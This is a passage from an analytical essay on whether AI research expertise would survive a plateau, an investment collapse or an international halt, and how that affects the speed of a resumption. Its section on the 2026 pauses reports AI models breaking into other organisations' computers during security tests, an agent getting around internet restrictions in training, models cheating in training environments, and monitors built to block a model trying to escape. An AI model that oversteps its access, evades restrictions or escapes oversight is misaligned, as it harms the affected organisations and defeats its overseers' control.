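10²⁵ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 50 years. A doctoral student can therefore learn a great deal about training networks at a university, but to take part in a very large run she has to work for a company, at least for a while.

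### What the companies publish

In 2013, Google's new recruits published most of what they learned. The leading American companies now say much less about their largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, often has to estimate the computing power behind a model from its test scores, because the developer hasn't disclosed enough to calculate it. An outsider who can't learn the size of a training run is unlikely to learn what went wrong during it.

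Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their trained models, have disclosed more about their methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. He compiled the list as an outsider, which shows how much codified knowledge is public. A laboratory starting from nothing in 2026 could read about methods that had taken others years to develop.

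Barnett also found that, among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power needed has doubled each year. At that rate it grows 32-fold in five years. Testing an expensive method for oneself therefore gets harder to afford, though reading about it stays free. But he concludes that a cap on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow the invention of new methods dramatically, which implies that researchers developed many existing methods on fairly modest equipment.

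Public methods haven't made it easy to assemble a team. According to *State of FM Training Report 2025* (2025), hiring people with a wide enough range of skills is a main concern for companies that want to train foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. The publisher, Neptune, sells software to these companies, so it has a reason to emphasize their difficulties. Still, the teams need specialists in data and software engineering as well as in neural networks, and a newcomer can't easily learn all of that from papers.

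Some of the skill matters only in very large training runs. Lockwood's *llm training at scale* lists problems peculiar to them. One is silent data corruption, in which a chip gets a sum wrong without reporting an error. Another is that all the chips normally have to keep in step, so one failure can stop the rest. Suppose a chip breaks down once every five years on average. A university with 16 chips would have a breakdown about every four months and could fix it without hurrying. A company with 16,000 chips would have one nearly every three hours. Its engineers must learn to detect faults quickly, replace the chip and restart from a recent copy of the weights, and they get this practice only while somebody is paying for runs of that size.

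Researchers also have to decide how long to train a model that they can afford to train only once, and they stop while it is still improving. To choose when, they train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as the models and datasets grow, and extrapolate to the large one. Fitting the curve is easy to learn, but learning when to distrust it probably takes several large runs.

### A plateau with paying customers

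If larger training runs stopped bringing much improvement but people kept paying for AI products, salaries would come out of revenue and most staff would have no reason to leave. Engineers would work on making the existing models cheaper and more reliable, which uses many of the same skills.

Companies would still have some reason to train new models, because a model trained in 2027 has no information about events in 2029. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could recover the cost of a $1 billion run if the new model raised its revenue by 2% for one year (ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers). Improvement would have to nearly stop before every company gave up runs of that size. Runs ten times larger would be much harder to justify, and the people who had prepared for them would have to work on something else.

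The first to leave would probably be researchers who care more about discovery than products and are famous enough to raise money. Departures from Google in the summer of 2026, when its flagship model had missed a planned June launch, partly illustrate this. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that within one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, decided to leave for OpenAI and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, for Anthropic. In August, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to look for breakthroughs in machine learning, science and engineering. *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* (The Indian Express) reports that shares in Google's parent company fell 4% after the news.

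The Week's *Google* (2026) describes an "exodus of AI talent", which is fair for the leaders of Gemini. Four of them had given a joint interview that spring, transcribed by thetranscriptdesk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. One recalled that Google had started the project because it was silly to split its people and computers among competing efforts. By the end of August, three of the four had left. The fourth, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the daily running of Google DeepMind.

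But these are six people, and Google had named more than a thousand contributors to an earlier Gemini model. All six went on to do research, and the four who founded Discovery Loop went together, so the departures scattered them only mildly. On September 30, 9to5Google reported that Google had announced Gemini 4. Most of the work on it must have been done before the six left in August, so it doesn't prove that Google can do without them. The model after Gemini 4 would be a better test.

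Google's trouble also differed from a plateau because the field was still moving fast and Google had fallen behind, so its researchers could join rivals that were ahead. In a general plateau, OpenAI and Anthropic would be stalled too. Top researchers would have fewer places to go within the field and might stay put, or they might leave it for subjects such as biology, where their skills would gradually diverge from those needed to train a language model.

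Commercial pressure can also narrow what the remaining researchers do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2025, paused projects outside the company's core business and moved teams to respond to a new Google model. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI vrea 8.000 de angajați până la finalul lui 2026*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications division, told teams to drop "side projects" and concentrate on coding tools, corporate customers and making ChatGPT more useful at work. Such decisions make sense for a company that is losing money, but they make it harder to pursue unfashionable research, which is how neural networks survived the winter. LeCun kept his job at AT&T in 1996 but worked on image compression for the next six years.

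Company headcounts would be a poor measure of this, because a company could double its staff during a plateau while the number of people training large models fell. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists five prominent recruits, including a researcher who had led work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the creator of a popular AI agent, a head of marketing, and an executive who managed business partnerships.

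Students would probably keep entering the field as long as there were jobs. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that Amazon was still recruiting 11,000 interns and junior employees, even though it sells programs that can write code and is well placed to automate junior work. Most of these recruits will never train a large model, however. What students would study is less certain. In Hinton's own group, several doctoral students of the late 1990s wrote theses on topics other than neural networks, and a professor in the 2030s might also steer her students towards whatever seemed to be working.

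### If the investors leave

A collapse of investment would be more dangerous, because spending has run far ahead of revenue. Platformer puts the annual revenue of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, at about $150 billion and its planned capital spending for 2026 at about $200 billion, most of it on AI infrastructure. The spending figure may cover Amazon as a whole. OpenAI alone has signed computing deals with Amazon worth up to $100 billion. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The Amazon deals are spread over several years, but OpenAI also has to pay its other suppliers and its staff.

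In March, according to Mediafax, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still losing money, and more than 90% of ChatGPT's 900 million users paid nothing. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in its latest funding round, at a valuation of $840 billion. If investors refused to put in more, the company would have to cut costs quickly, and dismissing employees is usually easier than getting out of a contract for computing power.

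Whether researchers stayed in their jobs would then depend heavily on their employer. Google could fund research through several bad years from advertising revenue, and Amazon and Alibaba could do so from retail revenue, if their managers wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic employ some of the most experienced people in the field but depend much more on investors. A long collapse could force both companies to break up teams or sell themselves.

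Researchers cost much less than the equipment they use. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees that year, who cost £258 million in total. Even at that rate, employing all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost about £12 billion a year. That is a small fraction of what Amazon alone was spending on equipment, so a few rich companies could keep the whole profession on their payrolls.

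Much of the £2.3 million was in shares, though, and shares lose value in a crash. If an employee gets £500,000 in salary and £1.8 million in shares, and the shares fall by 80%, her pay drops from £2.3 million to £860,000. Few employers outside AI would offer her more, so she has little financial reason to change subject. A junior colleague who earned £80,000, has just lost her job and needs a visa sponsor is in a much weaker position. Most of the people who left for good would be near the start of their careers, as with the American biologists whose grants arrived late.

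Layoffs so far have been too small to show whether a plateau would scatter AI researchers. CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta had cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts reached its older fundamental research laboratory but spared the group it had just recruited at great expense to build its most advanced models. Other companies were hiring eagerly, so the people who lost their jobs could find work in the field, whereas in a general collapse researchers from many companies would be looking at once. The example still shows whom a company protects, since Meta kept the people closest to its next model and let go of some whose work might have produced useful results in ten years.

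Large training runs would stop first. Luan says in the TechCrunch article *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* that each of the four research problems he thinks remain before AGI will need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He was explaining why he had given up his start-up to join Amazon, so he had a motive to stress the cost. But if he is even roughly right, a laboratory that lost its investors could not continue this work on a smaller budget, however loyal its staff were.

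Small and medium runs might even become more common. Companies in trouble would sell or rent out their chips cheaply, and a university that could afford 16 in 2026 might be able to afford 200. Scher and colleagues put the typical working life of an AI chip at no more than a few years, so the supply would not last, but a few cohorts of doctoral students would have time to train models that earlier students lacked the chips to train.

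### The pauses of 2026

In a pause, unlike a plateau, researchers stop work they believe would succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks in simulated settings called environments.

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of this training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September it stopped more training after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

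Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more detail about what the staff did. After the incidents it reported in July, Anthropic stopped external security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while engineers built a monitor that could block a model trying to escape. Most of this training had resumed by August 31.

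Anthropic had also interrupted work twice earlier in the year, on a larger scale. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than anyone could check them. Each environment's owners used the time to test and repair it, and reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In the same month the company began a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

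Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the reassignments alongside the later pauses, which could suggest that the July incidents caused the reassignments. By Anthropic's dates, most of these staff had returned to their old work before the incidents became known. The figure of 150 therefore doesn't measure how many people a pause in training left without work. Anthropic doesn't give that number, and it may be close to zero.

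Both companies have an interest in appearing careful, but there is little reason to doubt Anthropic's main claim relevant to expertise, that it moved people to related work and later moved them back. The pauses probably added to their skill, because someone who spends a month finding out how a model can cheat in her environment will build a better environment next time.

None of this is much evidence about a halt lasting years. The companies went on paying everyone, and staff expected to return within weeks, so nobody had to look for another job. A team would also lose only 4% of its experience in a month, even at Lockheed's rate of forgetting, which is surely too high for work based on code. A researcher may treat a suspension until October as a nuisance, but if her project were suspended until 2035, she would have to decide what to do with the rest of her career.

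A pause of a few weeks also doesn't reduce the supply of new researchers, because no student chooses a different subject over a two-week pause in August. A five-year pause would last longer than most doctorates, and a student who started during it might graduate without ever having worked with someone who was training a large model. Other companies also kept working during the 2026 pauses, which kept the field as a whole in practice, but an agreed halt would remove that protection.

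### What an international halt would do with researchers

The MIRI proposal is the most detailed plan for such a halt, and it covers researchers directly. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect the halt might have to last decades, and they acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

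The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and take place under inspection, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models trained with far less compute than the largest of 2025. Groups with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

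Students could still get a good deal of practice. By the calculation used earlier, a university with 16 H100s could do a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days without needing anyone's permission. That is more than 10,000 times as much computation as AlexNet needed. Students could learn to build networks, choose step sizes and find bugs, but not to keep 16,000 chips synchronized.

Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough on their own, according to Scher and colleagues, because methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need 10²² after

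ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone could train it without inspection. Barnett, who is also one of the authors of the agreement, had already found that caps on computing power wouldn't do much to stop new methods. The proposal therefore restricts research as well. It would cover better ways to train general-purpose systems, better AI chips, and ways to spread training over many sites where inspectors might miss it.

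Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from conducting, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing the banned research. Inspectors could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and work as auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people have the necessary skills.

The ban on teaching and supervising goes further than anything that happened during the winter, when Hinton could still take on students and teach them everything he knew. A professor could presumably still teach old methods, since the agreement restricts research that would advance the field. But a supervisor passes on her judgement by working with a student on an unsolved problem, and in restricted areas that would be a crime. Many students would also avoid neighbouring topics if choosing one might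 mean years of interviews with inspectors.

The approved runs wouldn't make up for this, because inspectors would check that they used only permitted methods, perhaps from a fixed list. A team could remain able to carry out a known method but lose the ability to improve it, because nobody would be allowed to try a new one. After fifteen years, the countries in the coalition might have plenty of competent practitioners but very few people who had ever led original research on general-purpose AI.

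But the agreement would also give governments a reason to keep existing researchers together, because an unemployed specialist might join a secret project or work in a country that hadn't signed. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. They also mention the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after 1945. AI researchers could move to permitted subjects such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, and companies could keep running their existing AI services.

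The proposal also depends on some experts remaining. One suggested condition for ending the halt is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has become a strong field with years of demonstrated success. Researchers can't study how a trained model behaves without knowing a lot about training. Much of the skill might therefore survive in alignment research, provided that the rules let researchers work with models that resemble the dangerous ones. It is unclear exactly which models inspectors would allow.

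Together, these measures would probably retain more researchers than a market collapse would, but do less to keep their research practice alive. Governments could afford to pay 5,000 specialists for as long as they liked. But if they succeeded in paying them to do something else for twenty years, the specialists would retire knowing methods from 2026, and hardly anyone would have learned to replace them.

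### Weighing retention against dispersal

One reason to expect the profession to survive is its size. If nine in ten of the 5,000 technical staff left, 500 would remain, ten times as many as Bengio counted in 2014. The few dozen specialists who worked through the winter were enough to bring neural networks back. The field also earns money now, which it barely did in 2000. Its basic tools are public, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models, had 8 million users by April 2025, so the knowledge of how to train a network is very unlikely to be lost.

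The opposing case depends on the cost of practice. During the winter, LeCun's group could continue with a few salaries and ordinary computers. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the CIFAR programme's annual budget of $500,000 would have bought only 16 H100s in 2025, and a GPT-4-scale training run would take half a century on them. A small group of believers couldn't keep the skill of doing such runs alive at their own expense. They would need a company or a government to keep paying for very large runs, and that funding might end in a long plateau or a pause.

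Secrecy makes this worse. LeCun and his colleagues had published much of what they knew by the time AT&T broke up its laboratory, and they published more afterwards. If a company closed now, its records of failed training runs could end up with creditors, who might understand their value as little as NCR understood the value of its patents.

When star researchers change companies, they break up teams, and the company they leave can lose the people who know why its systems are designed as they are. But a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI takes her judgement with her, even if she leaves every document behind. After years of such moves, probably few important tricks are known to only one company. Luan himself worked at OpenAI, his own start-up and Amazon, which he left after less than two years, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.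 The moves of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that dispersal within a thriving field does little harm, but they can't show what would happen if the only jobs were in other fields.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Size, revenue and public code protect the ability to design networks and train them at modest scale, which would very likely survive any of the three cases. Secrecy and the cost of practice threaten the ability to run very large training jobs. Perhaps a few thousand people have that ability now, and it would start to fade within a few years of the last large run. Companies that operate big data centres for customers would keep some of it, because their engineers also have to deal with chips that break down. But those engineers can send a customer's question to another chip, so they get less practice at keeping thousands of chips synchronised.

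A reasonable guess is that a plateau with healthy revenue would keep most of today's expertise for ten years or more, although the most adventurous researchers would leave. A collapse of investment would probably break up several leading teams within two years and leave the core expertise at three or four rich companies. Even this could be too optimistic, because those companies also answer to shareholders, and a manager who has just written off $100 billion of equipment may not want to fund another large training run. A strictly enforced halt would do the least harm in its first two years and the most after fifteen.

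In all three cases the loss would begin with people who had not yet had a chance to learn. A company could keep every senior researcher and still be in trouble if no one under 35 had worked on a large training run from beginning to end. Companies don't usually publish how many of their researchers under 35 have done so, so outsiders trying to judge the health of the field would have to ask.

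## How retained or lost expertise changes the speed of a resumption

A company that has lost expertise may not notice until it tries to resume research. By then it may have far more computing power than before, because chips can accumulate while researchers are idle. The illustrative model below uses assumed numbers to show how lost expertise and added computing power might together affect the speed of a resumption.

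Let C be computing power and S the skill stock, meaning the amount of usable expertise in the field. Both equal 1 when the halt begins. Research speed is

R = √(C × S)

If the numbers of researchers and chips both double, research goes twice as fast. If only one doubles, it goes 41% faster, because extra chips help less when there are too few researchers to use them.

Suppose the halt lasts three years and computing power doubles every year, so C reaches 8. A field that keeps 90% of its skill each year has 0.9³ = 0.73 of it left, and resumes at √(8 × 0.73), or about 2.4 times its old speed. A field that keeps only 50% each year has one eighth left, and resumes at √(8 × 0.125) = 1.0 times its old speed, despite having eight times the computing power. Lockheed's estimated rate of forgetting would put a field between these two.

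If the depleted field then doubles its skill every year, it reaches the other field's level after log₂(0.73/0.125), or about two and a half years. In that time it does 4.1 years' worth of research at the old speed, while the field that kept its skill does 6.1 years' worth (assuming its own skill and both fields' computing power stay constant). The faster field does the extra two years' worth in about ten months, so in this example losing most of the skill sets a field back by about ten months. If skill doubled only every two years, as the number of active researchers roughly did after 2012, the setback would be about 20 months.

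### Changing the assumptions

The square root gives computing power and skill equal weight, which may be wrong. In the extreme case, the scarcer input alone sets the pace, and R is the smaller of C and S. For example, if only one engineer can find the faulty chip that keeps stopping a training run, buying more chips doesn't help.

| Assumption | Speed if 90% of skill is kept each year | Speed if 50% is kept | Ratio |
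|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, computing power up eightfold | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, computing power only doubles | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Computing power has 80% of the weight (C⁰·⁸S⁰·²) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Skill has 80% of the weight (C⁰·²S⁰·⁸) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Scarcer input sets the pace, inputs balanced before the halt | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| Scarcer input sets the pace, four times more skill than needed before the halt | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

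The second row matters because a collapse in investment would also slow chip purchases. Both fields would then restart more slowly, but keeping the skill would give the same advantage. Retention matters most in the last two rows. But if a field began with 64 times more skill than its computers could use, it could lose seven eighths of that skill and still run as fast as its hardware allowed.

The scarcer input probably sets the pace in the first months after a halt, when a team has to work with the people and machines it has. Over several years, people can write software that saves labour or run smaller experiments that save computing power, so the square root becomes more realistic. A weakness of all the versions is that S counts every kind of skill alike, although a depleted field could train new practitioners in about a year but would need five to ten years to produce new research leaders.

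### What held up the revival until 2012

For most of the winter, the revival of neural networks was held back mainly by hardware. A typical computer of 2003 would have needed about 150 years to train AlexNet. Even if the field had had five times as many specialists, and they had found ways to train it another ten times faster, the run would still have taken 15 years.

Slow hardware no longer explains the delay after 2010. If the graphics cards of 2010 were only a third as fast as Krizhevsky's, training AlexNet would have taken 15 to 18 days, less than the 20 days Microsoft's speech team put up with. Yet nobody entered such a network in the first two ImageNet contests, not even NEC with its Bell Labs veterans, so the delay was due partly to a lack of skill and partly to a lack of belief that the skill was worth using.

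A bigger field might also have got the hardware and data sooner. Simard's group at Microsoft had a convolutional network running on a graphics chip in 2006, but few people followed it up. With hundreds of specialists looking for harder problems, somebody might have collected a million labelled pictures before the ImageNet group did. This is speculation, but it suggests that hardware and skill were not fully separate causes. A fair estimate is that the shortage of specialists accounted for two years, or perhaps four, of a winter that lasted about 17.

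Skill became the scarce resource almost as soon as AlexNet won, when companies began competing for Bengio's 50 or so experts. The square root fits this history rather badly because it implies that each lost specialist slows research a little, whereas the breakthrough in image recognition needed three people and the spread of the method needed thousands. This suggests that after a future halt, the date of the first big result would depend on whether at least one competent team survived, and the pace after that would depend on how many others could copy that result. Such a team would have to be larger now, though perhaps still fewer than 200 people.

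### Skill that a company can store on a disk

Today's AI systems can explain why a ten-layer network won't train and often fix the fault, which no program could do in 2012. Part of the field's expertise is therefore now stored in these systems' weights.

The largest claims about this come from Anthropic, which sells the systems. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier, higher figure for Claude's share of the code. According to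 Anthropic, that figure included scripts and experimental code, while the newer one covers only code merged for production.

Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In another Anthropic survey, which METR (2026) describes in a July post, four of 18 respondents thought that three months of work on the software around the model would let it replace an entry-level researcher.

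In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Until they do, the 26% is best treated as self-reported, though the increase is easy to believe.

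### Can AI systems reproduce research?

A depleted field would first have to repeat its predecessors' work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this for 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. An agent received a paper and had to write all the code without seeing the original. The team worked with one of each paper's authors to break its results into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all, and another AI model graded the agents' work against them.

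The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while an agent using OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The o1 agent was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour. The written record also has gaps, even in a field where everything is text. Starace and colleagues had to give both the people and the agents notes from the original authors to clarify what the papers left vague, and they found that the authors' published code was often incomplete or faulty.

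The other main test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants publish every record-breaking program. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents one record and asked them to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

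(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next human time)

An agent's score is the share of the speedup between one record and the next that it reproduces. If the old record is 10 minutes and the next is 8, an agent that reaches 9 scores 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. With the improvement described in three forms, including pseudocode, the best agent averaged 46%. Each of these attempts started from a working program written by a person. When the best agent had to build on its own previous program instead, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. Small faults evidently accumulated, which would be a serious problem for a field trying to rebuild itself from its archives with nobody to check the work.

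But both tests used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which the agent gets the original code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Prime Intellect, an AI company that entered its own agent software, published more recent speedrun results in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* in August 2026. Its version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes and mainly allows changes to the training rule. The company ran 18 models on powerful chips, some for more than a week, with no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of that gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

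Most of the models tried similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. The weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad run, or treated their own programming errors as proof that it didn't work. Many people did the same with deep networks before 2006. The stronger ones repeated doubtful experiments and retried rejected ideas after changing something else. None found a fundamentally new method, which surprised Prime Intellect. The company isn't sure whether this was because of the contest or the models.

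However, a contest like this may not need many new methods. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that people and agents had set on the original speedrun by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and inventions for 1.6. Four of the records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR classified none of the four as a deep idea, though one system found that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a field that resumed after a halt could make a lot of progress by applying ideas that were already published, and AI systems are getting good at this.

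### Can they conduct research?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a major conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI models, paid access to graphics chips, and the open internet. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

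The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course again. They spent less than half their AI budget. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses in the design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

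Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and got similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that model below the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis's team plans to test some of them.

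Anthropic's own data show a similar weakness in judgement. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then had its models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's proposal higher only about 20% of the time.

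### What weights and code would preserve

A trained model keeps its abilities for as long as its weights are stored, whereas researchers retire and forget. After a ten-year halt, a company that had kept its best model on disk would still have a model that could program competently and had been trained on nearly everything the field had published by then. It could write and debug training code, reproduce many published methods and tune a program towards a fixed target.

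A stored model might even preserve some of the know-how peculiar to large clusters, such as how to look for faults. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. But it needed a live cluster to experiment on, and a stored model wouldn't contain knowledge of faults in chips that nobody had yet run at scale. Choosing the question and knowing when to abandon an approach would still require people who had stayed in practice.

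The effect on the model depends on whether these skills can replace one another. Suppose that AI systems hold half of the skill stock and lose none of it, while people forget at the faster rate. After three years S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.56, and the field resumes at 2.1 times its old speed instead of 1.0. If people had kept 90% of their skills each year, it would resume at 2.6 times, so people's retention would matter much less. The AI half might grow, since a company with eight times as many chips can run more copies, although it can't use the same chips for training. This form of expertise can now accumulate much as hardware does, which was impossible during the winter. But extra copies of a model would probably add less than extra people, because they tend to produce the same ideas.

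If judgement is a separate skill that everything else has to wait for, losing experts can slow the field even when AI does the rest of the work. Suppose judging what to do took a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI systems now do the rest instantly. Each researcher can then get through five times as much. But if only an eighth of those with good judgement are left, the field moves at 5/8 of its old speed, however many copies of the AI systems it runs. The results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest that in mid-2026 this was closer to the truth for open-ended research. The more optimistic version seems to fit engineering better.

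AI systems may also be reducing people's skills. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for help with a script, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Asking for help is also how newcomers learn what experienced colleagues have never written down. If a halt also made the models unavailable, because their owner had gone bankrupt or an agreement restricted their use, the remaining people might know less than the same number of people did in 2020.

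### Reasons to doubt that retention helps

Old expertise can mislead researchers. Experts in computer vision spent years designing features by hand and were slow to accept a method that learned them. Hinton's own group believed that deep networks needed pre-training, which turned out to be mostly wrong. If today's methods stop improving because they have reached a real limit, the people who know them best may be poorly placed to find a replacement, or to judge one when they review other researchers' papers. Anthropic considers such a stall unlikely but acknowledges that overcoming one might require a successor to the transformer, the design behind all the leading models.

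The history only partly supports this objection. AlexNet was an old design by people who had never given it up, and it won because computers had become fast enough to train it. Retained expertise speeds a resumption if the next advance is an existing idea that needs better hardware, but may slow it if the advance is a new idea. Nobody can know in advance which it will be, so there is a case for preserving several schools of thought and not only the largest teams.

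Scattered researchers may also find better methods than those who stay together. Werbos found backpropagation while the field was scattered, but hardly anyone who needed it was still in the field to learn of it. Scattering researchers probably leads to a wider variety of methods but slower adoption, and a three-year halt would be too short for much of that variety to appear.

A more serious complication is that retained teams would keep improving their methods during the halt. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, they would cut it 27-fold over three years. Counted as extra computing power, this turns the eightfold growth in chips into 216-fold growth, and a field that kept 90% of its skill a year would resume at √(216 × 0.73), or 12.5 times its old speed. The threefold rate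 comes from a field working at full speed with large experiments, so it is too high for a halt. But even a factor of √3 a year would give 5.5 times the old speed, more than twice the 2.4 in the basic case. The researchers' work during the halt could therefore affect the speed of a resumption more than how much skill they retained. An agreement that also banned research on better methods would remove most of this effect, if governments could enforce it.

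### A sudden or a gradual resumption

A resumption is sudden if AI systems improve within months by as much as they would otherwise have improved over several years. This requires an overhang and somebody able to use it at once. Soon after the halt ended, a company with a practised team could start a training run eight times larger than its last one, and better methods might make that run equivalent to one 40 or 200 times larger. The jump could happen even if average skill across the field were quite low, because only one company would have to succeed, just as one team was enough in 2012.

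If nobody still knew how to do very large training runs, the first attempts would probably fail or waste much of their computing power, and teams would work up from smaller ones. Outsiders would have more time to test each model before the next one appeared. Stored AI systems make this gradual path less likely than it would have been ten years ago, because they would help a new team avoid many early mistakes.

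A slower resumption would not necessarily be safer, however, because people who lose practice in training models also lose practice in finding out what is wrong with them. A team that has never run a large cluster might leave a model with access it shouldn't have, as even experienced companies did in the tests of 2026. Skill would also fade unevenly. If either the United States or China let its teams disperse and the other didn't, the resumption would be gradual in the first country and sudden in the second. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and its main worry is that whoever kept going would take the lead. A country that merely kept its researchers in better practice would have a similar but smaller advantage.

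### Should safety projects hire idle capability researchers?

Many of the researchers left idle by a halt could work on safety, which has plenty of room for them, because they understand how models behave in training. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. This may understate the effort because, as Raj notes, safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

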